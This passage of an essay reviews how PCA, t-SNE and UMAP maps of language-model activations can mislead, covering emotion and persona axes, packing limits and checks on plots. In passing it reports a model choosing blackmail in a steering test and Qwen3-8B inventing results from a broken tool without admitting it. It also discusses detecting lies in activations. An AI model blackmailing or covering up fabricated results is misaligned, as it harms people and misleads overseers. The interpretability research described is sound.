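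In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) got results that depended more on the layer and the stories. They studied two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, with nine stories per emotion. In Gemma, the first axis matched pleasantness best at layer 16, with a correlation of 0.83. With one set of stories, the match had fallen almost to zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed between those layers, so the model probably still represented pleasantness, but no longer along the axis with the most variance. A reader looking at a plot from layer 18 could easily have concluded that the model no longer represented pleasantness.

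The online project *Gemotions* used Gemma 4 31B and 171,000 stories. Its first axis separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions in all 11 layers examined. The second axis ran from stubborn and vindictive to serene and nostalgic, which isn't quite the same as arousal.

| Study | Model | Pleasantness on first axis | Arousal on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
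| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67, only with all 171 emotions |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Up to 0.83 | Up to 0.41 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Up to 0.76 | Up to 0.45 |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma 4 31B | Clear, no correlation given | Not a clean match |

The figures marked "up to" are the best from dozens of layers, so they somewhat overstate how well the smaller models did. With van der Ben and colleagues' other set of stories, which Apertus wrote, neither model's correlation with arousal exceeded 0.21.

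None of the three projects repeated the preference test, and only *Gemotions* tried steering, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The model chose blackmail in 82 of 100 trials with the "calm" vector added and in 91 of 100 with it subtracted. If the vector had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise about 6% of the time. The Gemma studies reproduce the first axis of the plot well and the second only partly, but they add little evidence that the model uses either axis.

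### From fantastical characters to assistants

Language models can also play characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and wrote five sets of instructions for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under each set of instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activation vectors for the fully in-character answers and, separately, for the partly in-character ones. They then applied PCA to the averages.

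In all three models, the first axis runs from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' answers without a role lie almost at the assistant end of this axis but closer to the middle of the other axes.

The first axis is very similar across the models. The roles' positions along it have a correlation above 0.92 between any two of them. The second axis is also similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), but Gemma's is different. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama falls to 0.56, and Gemma's axis has almost nothing in common with either. The vertical axis of a persona plot can therefore mean different things in different models, even when the horizontal axis means much the same.

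The amount of variance that a two-dimensional plot leaves out also varies. Capturing 70% of the variance among roles took between 4 and 19 axes, depending on the model. In a sample of 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona axes accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

The axes also depend on which roles are chosen. A list of only office jobs would have no roles such as ghost or bard at the far end of the first axis. As a partial check, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles. The first axis again separated traits typical of an assistant, such as "methodical", from traits such as "flippant".

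### Pushing a model away from its usual character

Lu and colleagues steered the models along what they called the Assistant Axis, which is the average for ordinary answers minus the average of the role vectors. They preferred it to the first PCA axis because another model's first PCA axis might not separate assistants from other characters. In the middle layer of each model, the cosine between the two directions was above 0.71, which means the angle between them was less than about 45°. When Lu and colleagues compared the two, the Assistant Axis was as effective as the PCA axis. The steering results are therefore relevant to the plotted axis, unlike those in the emotion study.

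They chose 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play while calling themselves AIs. They then asked questions such as "What is your name?" while steering the models away from that end. All three models became more likely to abandon the assistant identity. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

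The persona that replaced the assistant depended on the model. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma usually took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. A reader couldn't have predicted these differences from the plot, since the first axis is nearly the same in all three models.

With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues suggest that this prose reflects the average character at the far end of the axis, which fits the bards and ghosts there. But a large enough push can take a model's state outside its normal range, as happened along the straight lines between days, and this may partly explain the strange prose. The changes under weaker steering are better evidence of how the models use the axis.

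*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only for measurement. The researchers steered with individual sparse autoencoder features linked to storytelling and measured how far the model's state moved along it, from assistant towards role-play. They say they don't treat it as the only direction that could represent the assistant. It seems safer to read Lu and colleagues' results the same way, since two directions up to 45° apart worked about equally well.

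## How much of the original structure can two dimensions keep?

The persona axes that Lu and colleagues found accounted for at most about a third of the variance in ordinary chat responses, and a flat plot can show only two of those axes. Another method might have kept more, but every method is limited by how little structure two dimensions can hold. How much that matters depends on what we want the map to keep.

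### Why a plane can't keep distances

A plane can hold three activation vectors at equal distances from one another, as the corners of a triangle, but not four.

The distortion grows with the number of vectors. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are typically all about the same distance apart. Suppose we have 10,000 such vectors, each about 1 unit from the others, and we scale the map so that the two closest dots are also 1 unit apart. We can then draw a disc of diameter 1 around every dot without any overlap. If the two farthest dots are $D$ apart, the discs all lie in a region at most $D+1$ across, so their total area is at most that of a circle of diameter $D+1$. This gives $(D+1)^2\ge 10{,}000$, so the farthest pair on the map is at least 99 times as far apart as the closest pair, even though the two pairs are about equally far apart in activation space.

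Much of the evidence about real data comes from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and map the cells with the same methods. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared the largest and smallest distances within groups of mouse cells. On two-dimensional maps, the ratio between them was 4 to 200 times as large as in the original data.

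There is also a well-known positive result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It guarantees that we can project any $n$ points to $k$ dimensions and change every squared distance by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, as long as

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

A random projection usually preserves the distances between points approximately if it has enough dimensions. Each dimension is a random weighted sum of the original coordinates and gives a rough estimate of the squared distance between two points. Averaging more of these estimates makes the result more accurate. For 10,000 points and a tolerance of 10%, *Random Projection*, in scikit-learn's user guide, gives 7,894 dimensions. For a million points it gives 11,841, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

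These numbers of dimensions are enough to guarantee the result, but fewer may also work. LLaMA-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, about half of the 7,894, and leaving its vectors unchanged keeps every distance exactly. If 10,000 points lay on a flat sheet, two dimensions would be enough. Chari and Pachter overlook this when they write that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% "would require" at least 1,842 dimensions. That figure matches another version of the guarantee, $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't rule out success with fewer. Larsen and Nelson proved in 2017 that some sets of points need a number of dimensions that grows with $\ln n$, but whether a particular set of activations does depends on its shape.

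### Is it easier to keep neighbours together?

t-SNE and UMAP give up on most distances and try to keep neighbours close. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked how many dimensions this weaker aim needs. They start from a graph that links each point to its neighbours. A map preserves the graph with threshold ratio $\alpha$ if there is some distance $r$ such that

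$$\text{neighbours: } d<r,\qquad\text{non-neighbours: } d\ge\alpha r,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two dots. With $\alpha=1$, we could recover every link by drawing a circle of radius $r$ around each dot, because its neighbours would all be inside and everything else outside. With $\alpha=0.5$, a non-neighbour may come as close as half of $r$, so some will be mixed in with the neighbours. How far away the other non-neighbours lie doesn't matter.

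Even this can be impossible. Suppose a vector H has six neighbours, and no two of the six are neighbours of each other. With $\alpha=1$, all six dots must be less than $r$ from H and at least $r$ from one another. Any two of them must then be more than 60° apart as seen from H, and six such angles would add up to more than 360°. So a plane can hold at most five such neighbours. With $\alpha=0.5$ there is room for more, but comparing areas again shows that 26 would be too many.

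Each extra dimension multiplies the number of dots that fit around H. The number of dimensions needed for a hub with $n$ separate neighbours therefore grows with the logarithm of $n$. Snoeck and colleagues extend this packing argument to other graphs in which many points are only a few links apart but few are neighbours of one another. For $n$ of at least 82, they prove that all but a tiny fraction of graphs (at most $2^{-n/5}$) need a dimension of at least

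$$\frac{\log_2 n-2}{2\log_2(8/\alpha)}.$$

This bound rules out flat maps only for large numbers of points. It applies to any space with distances, so it uses a general definition of dimension, the smallest $d$ for which $2^d$ balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. Covering a disc takes at least seven discs of half its radius, which is more than $2^2$ but fewer than $2^3$, so a plane has dimension 3 under this definition. With $\alpha=1$ the bound is $(\log_2 n-2)/6$, which is only 1.9 for 10,000 points and exceeds 3 only when $n$ is above $2^{20}$, or about a million. With $\alpha=0.5$, $n$ must be above about 67 million.

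The results for ordinary Euclidean space are much stricter. With $\alpha=1$, nearly all graphs on $n$ points need at least $n/15-1/4$ dimensions, which rules out the plane for as few as 34 points and requires at least 667 dimensions for 10,000. The proof counts graphs. A hundred points form 4,950 pairs, each either linked or not, so there are $2^{4950}$ possible graphs. Arrangements of 100 points in the plane can produce at most about $2^{1814}$ of them, so almost no graph on 100 points can be drawn faithfully in the plane.

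"Almost every graph" here refers to graphs in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked, and activation data need not resemble them. In such a graph, each point is linked to about half the others, and two neighbours of the same point are no more likely to be linked than any other pair. But in activation space, two vectors that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Snoeck and colleagues point out that rings, chains and fully linked groups need only a few dimensions, however many points they have.

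They also study graphs that look more like real data, but the explicit bounds for these graphs are weak at ordinary sizes. For random graphs in which every point has 16 neighbours, close to UMAP's default of 15, the general bound rules out the plane only above roughly 19 million points, and the strict Euclidean bound doesn't apply. For 10,000 points in ten equal clusters, where 90% of pairs within a cluster and 10% of pairs in different clusters are linked, the bound is about 1.2.

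Snoeck and colleagues conclude that two- and three-dimensional maps are "doomed to misrepresent a portion of the neighborhood structure". This is surely true for most sizable datasets, but their proofs don't establish how large the portion is, which they leave as an open question. For now, we have to measure it.

### What real maps keep

de Bodt and colleagues applied six methods with default settings to four datasets. Two contain gene measurements, from cells of the mouse cortex and from brain organoids, which are small lumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. The third contains human genomes from 26 populations. The fourth consists of paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. For each point, they checked how many of its ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the map.

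| Dataset | Points | t-SNE | UMAP | PCA | Multidimensional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 23,822 | 46% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| Brain organoids | 20,272 | 38% | 21% | 2% | 4% |
| 1000 Genomes Project | 3,450 | 20% | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 485,859 | 26% | 8% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

The Wikipedia row is probably the best guide to maps of language-model activations. The t-SNE map loses about three-quarters of each paragraph's nearest neighbours, and the UMAP map loses more than nine-tenths. Both still do far better than chance. Ten dots picked at random from nearly half a million would include a given neighbour only 0.002% of the time, so t-SNE kept more than 12,000 times as many neighbours as a random arrangement would.

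The figures for the two cell datasets somewhat overstate how much of the original structure the maps keep, because de Bodt and colleagues compared the maps with data they had already reduced to 50 dimensions with PCA instead of with the original measurements. That first reduction kept only 60–63% of the variance.

Which method keeps distances best depends on the measure. For one measure, we divide each pair's distance on the map by its original distance, scale these ratios to average 1, and calculate their variance. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to match all the distances at once, had the lowest variance on all four datasets, between 0.11 and 0.21, but a typical ratio was still off by a third to almost a half. Another measure is the correlation between original and map distances. Multidimensional scaling was best for the organoids (0.89) and Wikipedia (0.63), but PCA was best for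 the mouse cortex (0.92) and the genomes (0.83).

PCA did worse than t-SNE on the first measure in every dataset, although t-SNE isn't designed to preserve distances. This is probably because PCA puts many points that were far apart in almost the same spot, which gives ratios close to zero.

A good score for preserving distances doesn't guarantee a useful picture, either. De Bodt and colleagues found that multidimensional scaling turned the Wikipedia paragraphs into a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. The original distances were nearly all alike, so preserving them revealed little. UMAP and t-SNE did separate topics such as video games and mathematics.

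### How weak clusters can look strong

That success comes with a loss of information about relative distances. In the earlier example with vectors A, B and C, adding 10 to squared distances of 1 and 4 left t-SNE's neighbour probabilities unchanged, although it reduced the ratio of the farther distance to the nearer one from 2 to 1.13. t-SNE draws its map from the probabilities alone, so it can't show the difference.

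To turn this into a proof about whole datasets, Bergam and colleagues had to show that some set of vectors would still fit the distances if the same constant $C$ were added to every squared distance. One way is to give each vector its own new axis and move it $\sqrt{C/2}$ along that axis. Any two vectors then differ along two new axes, which adds $C/2+C/2=C$ to their squared distance.

For example, this weakens a pair of clusters with 50 vectors each, where all distances are 1 inside a cluster and 2 between clusters. The silhouette score is the average over all points of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means strong clusters, and a score near 0 means almost none.

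| Added to every squared distance | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score | Variance on first PCA axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.01 | 2.5% |

With the same starting layout, t-SNE produces the same map for all three rows, even though a vector in the last row is only about 1.5% farther from the other cluster than from its own. PCA also separates the two clusters in every row, but unlike t-SNE it gives a percentage of variance, which falls as the gap accounts for less of the variation in the data.

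Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any dataset with clusters, we can make the silhouette score as small a fraction of the original as we like without changing any of the maps t-SNE could settle on. They call the weakened dataset an impostor. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was almost impossible to tell from the real one. UMAP's maps of the two also looked alike, although some clusters moved. Many researchers first reduce the data with PCA, and t-SNE then no longer ignores the added constant completely. Even so, datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps in Bergam and colleagues' tests.

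The same trick shows how unstable t-SNE can be. If we add a very large constant to every squared distance in a dataset and then scale the results down, all the distances become almost equal but the map stays the same. We can do this to any dataset, so every map that t-SNE can produce can come from nearly equal distances. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got strikingly different maps. They chose those changes deliberately, and random errors of the same size would be very unlikely to produce a particular picture. Still, the result is a reason for caution with data such as the Wikipedia vectors, whose distances are already nearly equal.

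Ignoring an added constant can be an advantage. If every neuron in a wide layer carries some independent noise, the noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, much as the private axes do. t-SNE can then find groups that the noise would otherwise hide. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this, and show two clusters that look much the same on t-SNE maps as the number of dimensions rises from 250 to 4,000. This is useful for finding out whether two groups exist, but anyone who wants to know how different they are should measure that in activation space.

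The impostors also keep the order of neighbours. If B was closer to A than C was, it still is after we add 10 to both squared distances. So if the map correctly shows that certain vectors are more like one another than like the rest, the same is true of the impostor, though the difference may be too small to matter.

### Hidden outliers

An activation vector that is far from all the others can end up beside a cluster on a t-SNE map. The averaging step described earlier ensures that even an outlier's probabilities add up to at least half the average point's total. Similarities on the map shrink with distance, so if the outlier's dot is too far out, its similarities are too low to match its probabilities, and the program pulls it back in.

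Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an outlier can sit from the other points in a t-SNE map. They measure the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the rest, and divide its width by the distance across the rest of the map or by 1, whichever is larger. On a finished map with many points, this ratio can't be much above 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In their experiments it was seldom above 0.2.

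They also mapped 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hid outliers, and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

The same should happen to the very long vectors that language models produce at the first token. They can dominate a PCA plot but may look like a small, ordinary group on a t-SNE map. A remote dot on a UMAP map also need not be an outlier in activation space. For example, Ning and colleagues' stray dots almost coincided on the map even though their vectors were nearly perpendicular.

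### How one point can destroy a clustered picture

A distant outlier does little harm to the rest of a t-SNE map, but a point in the middle of the data can ruin it. In the experiment by Bergam and colleagues described earlier, one point at the average of the data hid two clear clusters in a set of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

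The added point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. Like H in the packing argument, it is a hub with hundreds of neighbours that aren't close to one another. These neighbours can't all fit around one dot in a plane, and t-SNE loses the clusters by pulling all the points toward the hub.

The effect is easiest to work out when the perplexity is 1, so that all of each point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. Two clusters with squared distances of 1 between points in the same cluster and 3 between points in different clusters have a silhouette score of 0.42. The average of all the data is at a squared distance of just under 1 from every point, so it is every point's nearest neighbour. The same would be true if all the points were equally far apart, with no clusters. The probabilities are identical in the two cases, so no t-SNE map could show whether the data had clusters.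 People normally use a much higher perplexity, but the experiments show that a hub can do serious damage at ordinary settings too.

The effect also appears with real text. Bergam and colleagues mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points, each made by averaging a cluster centre with ten random articles, halved the map's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers didn't make the topics less clear. With UMAP, a single central point disrupted the map less, but several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

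This can happen without anyone attacking the map. Averages are common in interpretability research, and someone might add the overall average to a t-SNE map of individual activation vectors as a reference point. If the vectors spread out in many directions, adding the average could change the map. It would be safer to leave it out, or to use PCA and place the average on the finished plot.

### When t-SNE is certain to show clusters

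Other proofs are more favourable to t-SNE. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the program increases the attraction between neighbours, recovers well-separated clusters. Each step in this phase moves a dot part of the way towards the average position of its neighbours. If each step covers 10% of the remaining distance and all the members of a cluster attract one another equally, the cluster shrinks to about 0.5% of its starting width in 50 steps. Dots in different clusters attract one another very little, so the clusters stay apart.

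Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE correctly displays clusters that meet certain conditions, and that it can recover part of the structure when the conditions aren't met. *EmbedOR* (2025) restates the conditions as requiring clusters to be roughly spherical and well separated, each with at least a tenth of the average number of points.

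Activations may well break these conditions. Activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, and a rare kind of input may have far fewer vectors than a common one. Bergam and colleagues cite 2021 work by Yang and colleagues, who found that t-SNE, even after reasonable tuning, failed to show clear clusters in some real datasets that didn't satisfy the conditions. A t-SNE map without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the activations have none.

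These guarantees also concern what the map will show given the data, while the reader of a plot has to infer the data's structure from the map. The impostors show that there can be no general guarantee about how strong the data's clusters are based on the map alone.

### The elephant dispute

Biologists have been arguing for several years about whether such maps are worth making. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps with its 30 nearest in the original data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the number of cells on only one of the two lists divided by the number on either list. The average was consistently above 0.7. A map with a distance of 0.7 has kept nearly half of the neighbours, not 30%, because each lost neighbour and its replacement both count as differences. For example, two lists of 30 that share 14 cells have a distance of about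 0.7.

Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving the distances between individual cells about as well as t-SNE or UMAP. The resulting map also preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as those methods, and sometimes better. They concluded that the shapes on t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary too, and that these maps are "counter-productive" for exploring data.

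Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measured only distances. When they checked each cell's ten nearest neighbours instead, t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15% of them in every dataset, while the elephant and PCA kept less than 5%. They also predicted each cell's type from its neighbours on the map, with over 90% accuracy for t-SNE and UMAP but under 62% for the other two.

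A map can lose most of the exact neighbours and still allow such accurate predictions. Suppose 1,000 vectors of the same type form a cluster far from everything else. If a map shuffled their positions at random inside the cluster, each vector would keep on average only about 1% of its ten nearest neighbours, but all its new neighbours would still be of the same type. The map would still show the cluster, though it would be nearly useless for finding which vectors in it are most alike.

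The reply compared the maps using cell types that the original researchers had found by clustering, which could favour maps that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and got the same result. The elephant example is a good reason not to read distances from t-SNE and UMAP maps, but it doesn't show that their clusters are arbitrary.

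Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide to cell types, so there is little point in preserving them. But we would also expect higher scores from a method that exaggerates clusters. Both explanations can be true, since the cell types may be real and still much less distinct than they look on the maps.

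The two sides agree that these maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations, but they disagree about using them for exploration. de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, defend this use by comparing maps to microscopes, which can show a researcher something unexpected before any test has confirmed it. They list discoveries that began with a map, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and errors that maps exposed, such as duplicated samples. The double clusters of house numbers that Rauber and colleagues noticed similarly led to a change in the data, after which the networks' accuracy rose. A false lead in this kind of work results in one failed experiment, so a map only needs to be right often enough to be worth following up.

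Chari and Pachter argue that it is hard to explore data with a picture when we don't know which properties the picture has kept. In their best example, two methods for merging cells from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well in the original space. On the UMAP maps, however, one method seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other seemed to have kept them apart. An interpretability researcher could be misled in the same way when comparing UMAP maps to see which of two training methods makes a model treat two kinds of prompt alike. The researcher could measure this directly by calculating, in activation space, the share of each vector's neighbours that come from the other kind of prompt.

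## How should a plot be checked, and what can other methods add?

Suppose a researcher asks a language model 500 factual questions twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to lie. They record the activation vector at the last token of each answer, map all 1,000 vectors with UMAP, and see two clusters, one of honest answers and one of lies. If the clusters reflect whether the model is lying, we could use them to detect lies. This example raises most of the problems that real plots do, and little of the checking involves looking at the map.

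### What else differs between the groups?

The prompts for lies and honest answers contain different instructions, and the vector at the last token can reflect anything earlier in the text. The clusters may therefore show only whether the prompt contained the word "lie". The lies may also be longer than the honest answers. If 90% of the lies had more than ten words and 90% of the honest answers had ten or fewer, sorting by length alone would classify 90% of the answers correctly.

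Using the same questions in both conditions balances the topics. The researcher should also match the answers for length and word each instruction in many ways, some without words such as "lie" or "truth". It would help to add answers in which the model writes false statements for a character in a novel. If these answers appear among the lies, the map probably separates true statements from false ones, whether or not anyone is being deceived.

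Real activations contain confounds like these. Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image classifier VGG16 on 500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, then used t-SNE to plot the activations of its last convolutional layer. Most pictures fell into a cat group or a dog group, but a few small clusters contained both animals. Their tool, FADEx, traced those clusters to grids and wire fences in the pictures. If only the cats had been photographed behind fences, clusters caused by the fences would have looked like evidence about cats.

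FADEx estimates which neurons determine where a dot lies. For an activation vector $x$ with dot $y$, it takes the nearest neighbours $x_\ell$ in activation space and fits the matrix $J$ that best predicts their dots:

$$y_\ell-y\approx J(x_\ell-x).$$

From $J$ it calculates the two perpendicular directions in activation space that move the dot most, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and how strongly the map stretches each, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The score of neuron $j$ is

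$$\phi_j=|x_j|\,\bigl(|v_{1j}|+s\,|v_{2j}|\bigr),\qquad s=\lambda_2/\lambda_1.$$

A neuron that is inactive for an image therefore always scores zero, even if its inactivity is the reason the dot lies where it does.

Meneses and colleagues also use $\lambda_1$ to show where a map stretches or shrinks neighbourhoods. On t-SNE maps of four datasets with at most 34 measurements per item, the correlation between $\lambda_1$ and the actual change in distances was 0.86 to 0.92. On three datasets with 166 to 784 measurements per item, it was only 0.37 to 0.63. Activation vectors often have even more dimensions, so this use of $\lambda_1$ may be less reliable for them.

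### Choosing the view in advance

The researcher should choose the layer before seeing any maps, because looking through many layers, or many pairs of PCA axes, makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance. A researcher with no basis for choosing can use half of the questions to pick a layer and the other half to test the claim.

The next check is to repeat the map with different random starts and settings, changing one thing at a time. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for a version of t-SNE that lays out graphs. In this version, the setting $\lambda$ changes how much each neighbour counts before the layout begins. The program raises a point's neighbour probabilities to whatever power makes them add up to $\lambda$, then divides by $\lambda$. For neighbours with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 1 changes nothing and a $\lambda$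 of 3 makes them equal. A $\lambda$ of 15 gives 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67, so the least likely neighbour becomes the most likely. A cluster may therefore split when $\lambda$ changes because the program was given different neighbours to preserve.

LambdaLens keeps the starting layout fixed while $\lambda$ changes, rotates the finished maps to align them, and measures how far the points have moved. The points moved on average by 85% of their typical distance from the centre on a graph of citations between papers, but by less than 10% on a graph of MNIST digits. Changing only the random starting layout moved them by roughly 17–27% on the graphs tested, so anyone who changed the layout and $\lambda$ together could easily attribute the movement to the wrong one. The six graphs came from citations, coauthorships, cells and digit images, not from a network's activations.

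We should expect positions on the honesty map to change between runs, but the groups of answers on either side of the gap need to stay mostly the same.

### Scoring the map

Two common scores compare each vector's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in activation space. Nearest-neighbour preservation is the share that the map keeps. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of vector $i$ in activation space, and $M_k(i)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest on the map, then for $n$ vectors

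$$P(k)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|.$$

Trustworthiness takes account of how wrong the false neighbours are. Let $U_k(i)$ be the vectors in $M_k(i)$ that aren't in $N_k(i)$, and let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of vector $j$ when we order all the others by their distance from $i$ in activation space. Then, for $k$ below $n/2$,

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

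A map can score zero on neighbour preservation and close to 1 on trustworthiness. Suppose the map of 1,000 answers replaces every vector's ten nearest neighbours with those ranked 11th to 20th. Preservation is zero, but the excess ranks add up to only 55 per vector, so trustworthiness is 0.994. A random arrangement scores about 0.5 on trustworthiness, so Wang and colleagues' best result on the coauthorship graph, 0.62, is only modestly above chance. A related score, continuity, swaps the roles of the map and the original space to penalise true neighbours that the map has separated.

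Neither score shows whether the gap between honest and dishonest answers is large, because both depend only on the order of neighbours. The impostor datasets described earlier kept that order even though their clusters became almost meaningless.

In *MEDAL*, Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026) measure how much of the original data can be rebuilt from a map. They make the map from part of the data and train a network to reproduce each point's position on it almost exactly. A second network, trained together with the first, rebuilds the original measurements from the two coordinates. They then pass unused data through both networks and calculate the squared error between the rebuilt and original measurements.

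On MNIST pixels, this error was lowest when UMAP used 35 neighbours. With 6 neighbours, the clusters looked sharper, but some held-out digits landed far from their own class. With 186, several classes ran together. For cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal, the error was lowest at a t-SNE perplexity of 499, far above the usual 30. Cells from a second macaque had larger errors when added to a map made from the first macaque's retina cells, so larger errors can be a sign that a map doesn't cover new data.

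MEDAL's four case studies use pixels or gene measurements, so we don't know how well it works on activations. Squared error also depends mostly on directions with high variance. If honesty accounted for 1% of the variance, a map that lost it completely could still get a good score. Chang and colleagues warn that if a map emphasises a false pattern, their networks will reproduce it.

### Testing the claim without the map

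The researcher can look for the two groups in the activation vectors directly. One way is to use the graph of neighbours that UMAP or t-SNE builds before drawing anything. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, define a vector's precision as the share of its total link weight that goes to vectors with the same label:

$$\mathrm{precision}_i=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{same label}}w_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

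In the earlier UMAP example, a vector had links of weight 1, 0.414, 0.414 and 0.172. If the vector comes from an honest answer, and only the second link leads to a lie, its precision is 0.79, the share of its link weight that goes to other honest answers. The other measure, recall, is based on how many of the vectors with the same label it has links to. If precision is low throughout the graph, no layout that follows the graph will separate the labels. When the labels are well separated in the graph but mixed on the map, the layout caused the mixing.

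Paired answers to the same question, such as an honest answer and a lie about the capital of France, have a lot in common, so each may be the other's nearest neighbour even if the model represents honesty clearly. Subtracting each pair's average from both of its vectors removes most of what the question contributes. The researcher can also train a probe.

Whatever the score, the researcher should compare it with scores from shuffled labels. The fair way to shuffle is within pairs, deciding at random for each question whether to swap its two labels. A probe has to be retrained after each shuffle. If the real score beats all of 999 shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation, but the result may still come from a confound such as answer length. An untrained copy of the model, the control that was useful for MNIST, would help to show how much of the separation comes from the wording alone.

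The probe then has to work on new questions. Both answers to a question must be in the same set, either training or test, because a probe trained on one answer can have an advantage on the other. New topics and new instructions are a harder test, and lies that nobody requested are harder still. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) produced suitable examples of unrequested lies in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave the model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. A direction that separates instructed lies but misses unrequested ones is of little use for catching a dishonest model.

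Intervening is worthwhile only after this. The researcher can subtract the average honest vector from the average dishonest one, add the difference while the model answers new questions, count the false answers, and compare that count with the results of adding random vectors of the same length. The researcher should also check that the steered model can still answer correctly when told that accuracy matters, because steering that merely impairs the model will produce false answers too.

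### Finding the structure first and drawing it afterwards

Some methods calculate a result in activation space and use the map only to display it. *k\* Distribution* (Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas, 2023) ranks each vector's neighbours by distance, records the position of the first one with a different label, $k^*$, and divides it by the number of vectors in the vector's class. If the 199 nearest neighbours of an honest answer are all honest and the 200th is a lie, $k^*$ is 200, or 0.4 after dividing by the 500 honest answers.

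They then plot these values for the whole class. If most are high, with a skewness below −0.5, they call the class clustered. If most are low, with a skewness above 0.5, they call it fractured, because its vectors lie in several groups with other classes between them. If the skewness is between these thresholds, they call the class overlapped. The plot makes it easy to compare classes, layers or networks of different widths, but it discards distances, as Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge. Each value also depends on a single neighbour, so one mislabelled answer in the middle of a cluster could lower the values for most of the cluster.

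Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, draw a graph instead. They sort activation vectors by length into overlapping ranges and cluster the vectors within each range by their distances in activation space. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if they share a vector. Suppose points on a circle are sorted into three overlapping ranges by their distance from the lowest point. The nearest range gives one cluster at the bottom, the middle range gives one on each side, and the farthest gives one at the top. The four linked nodes form a loop, so the graph keeps the circle's shape.

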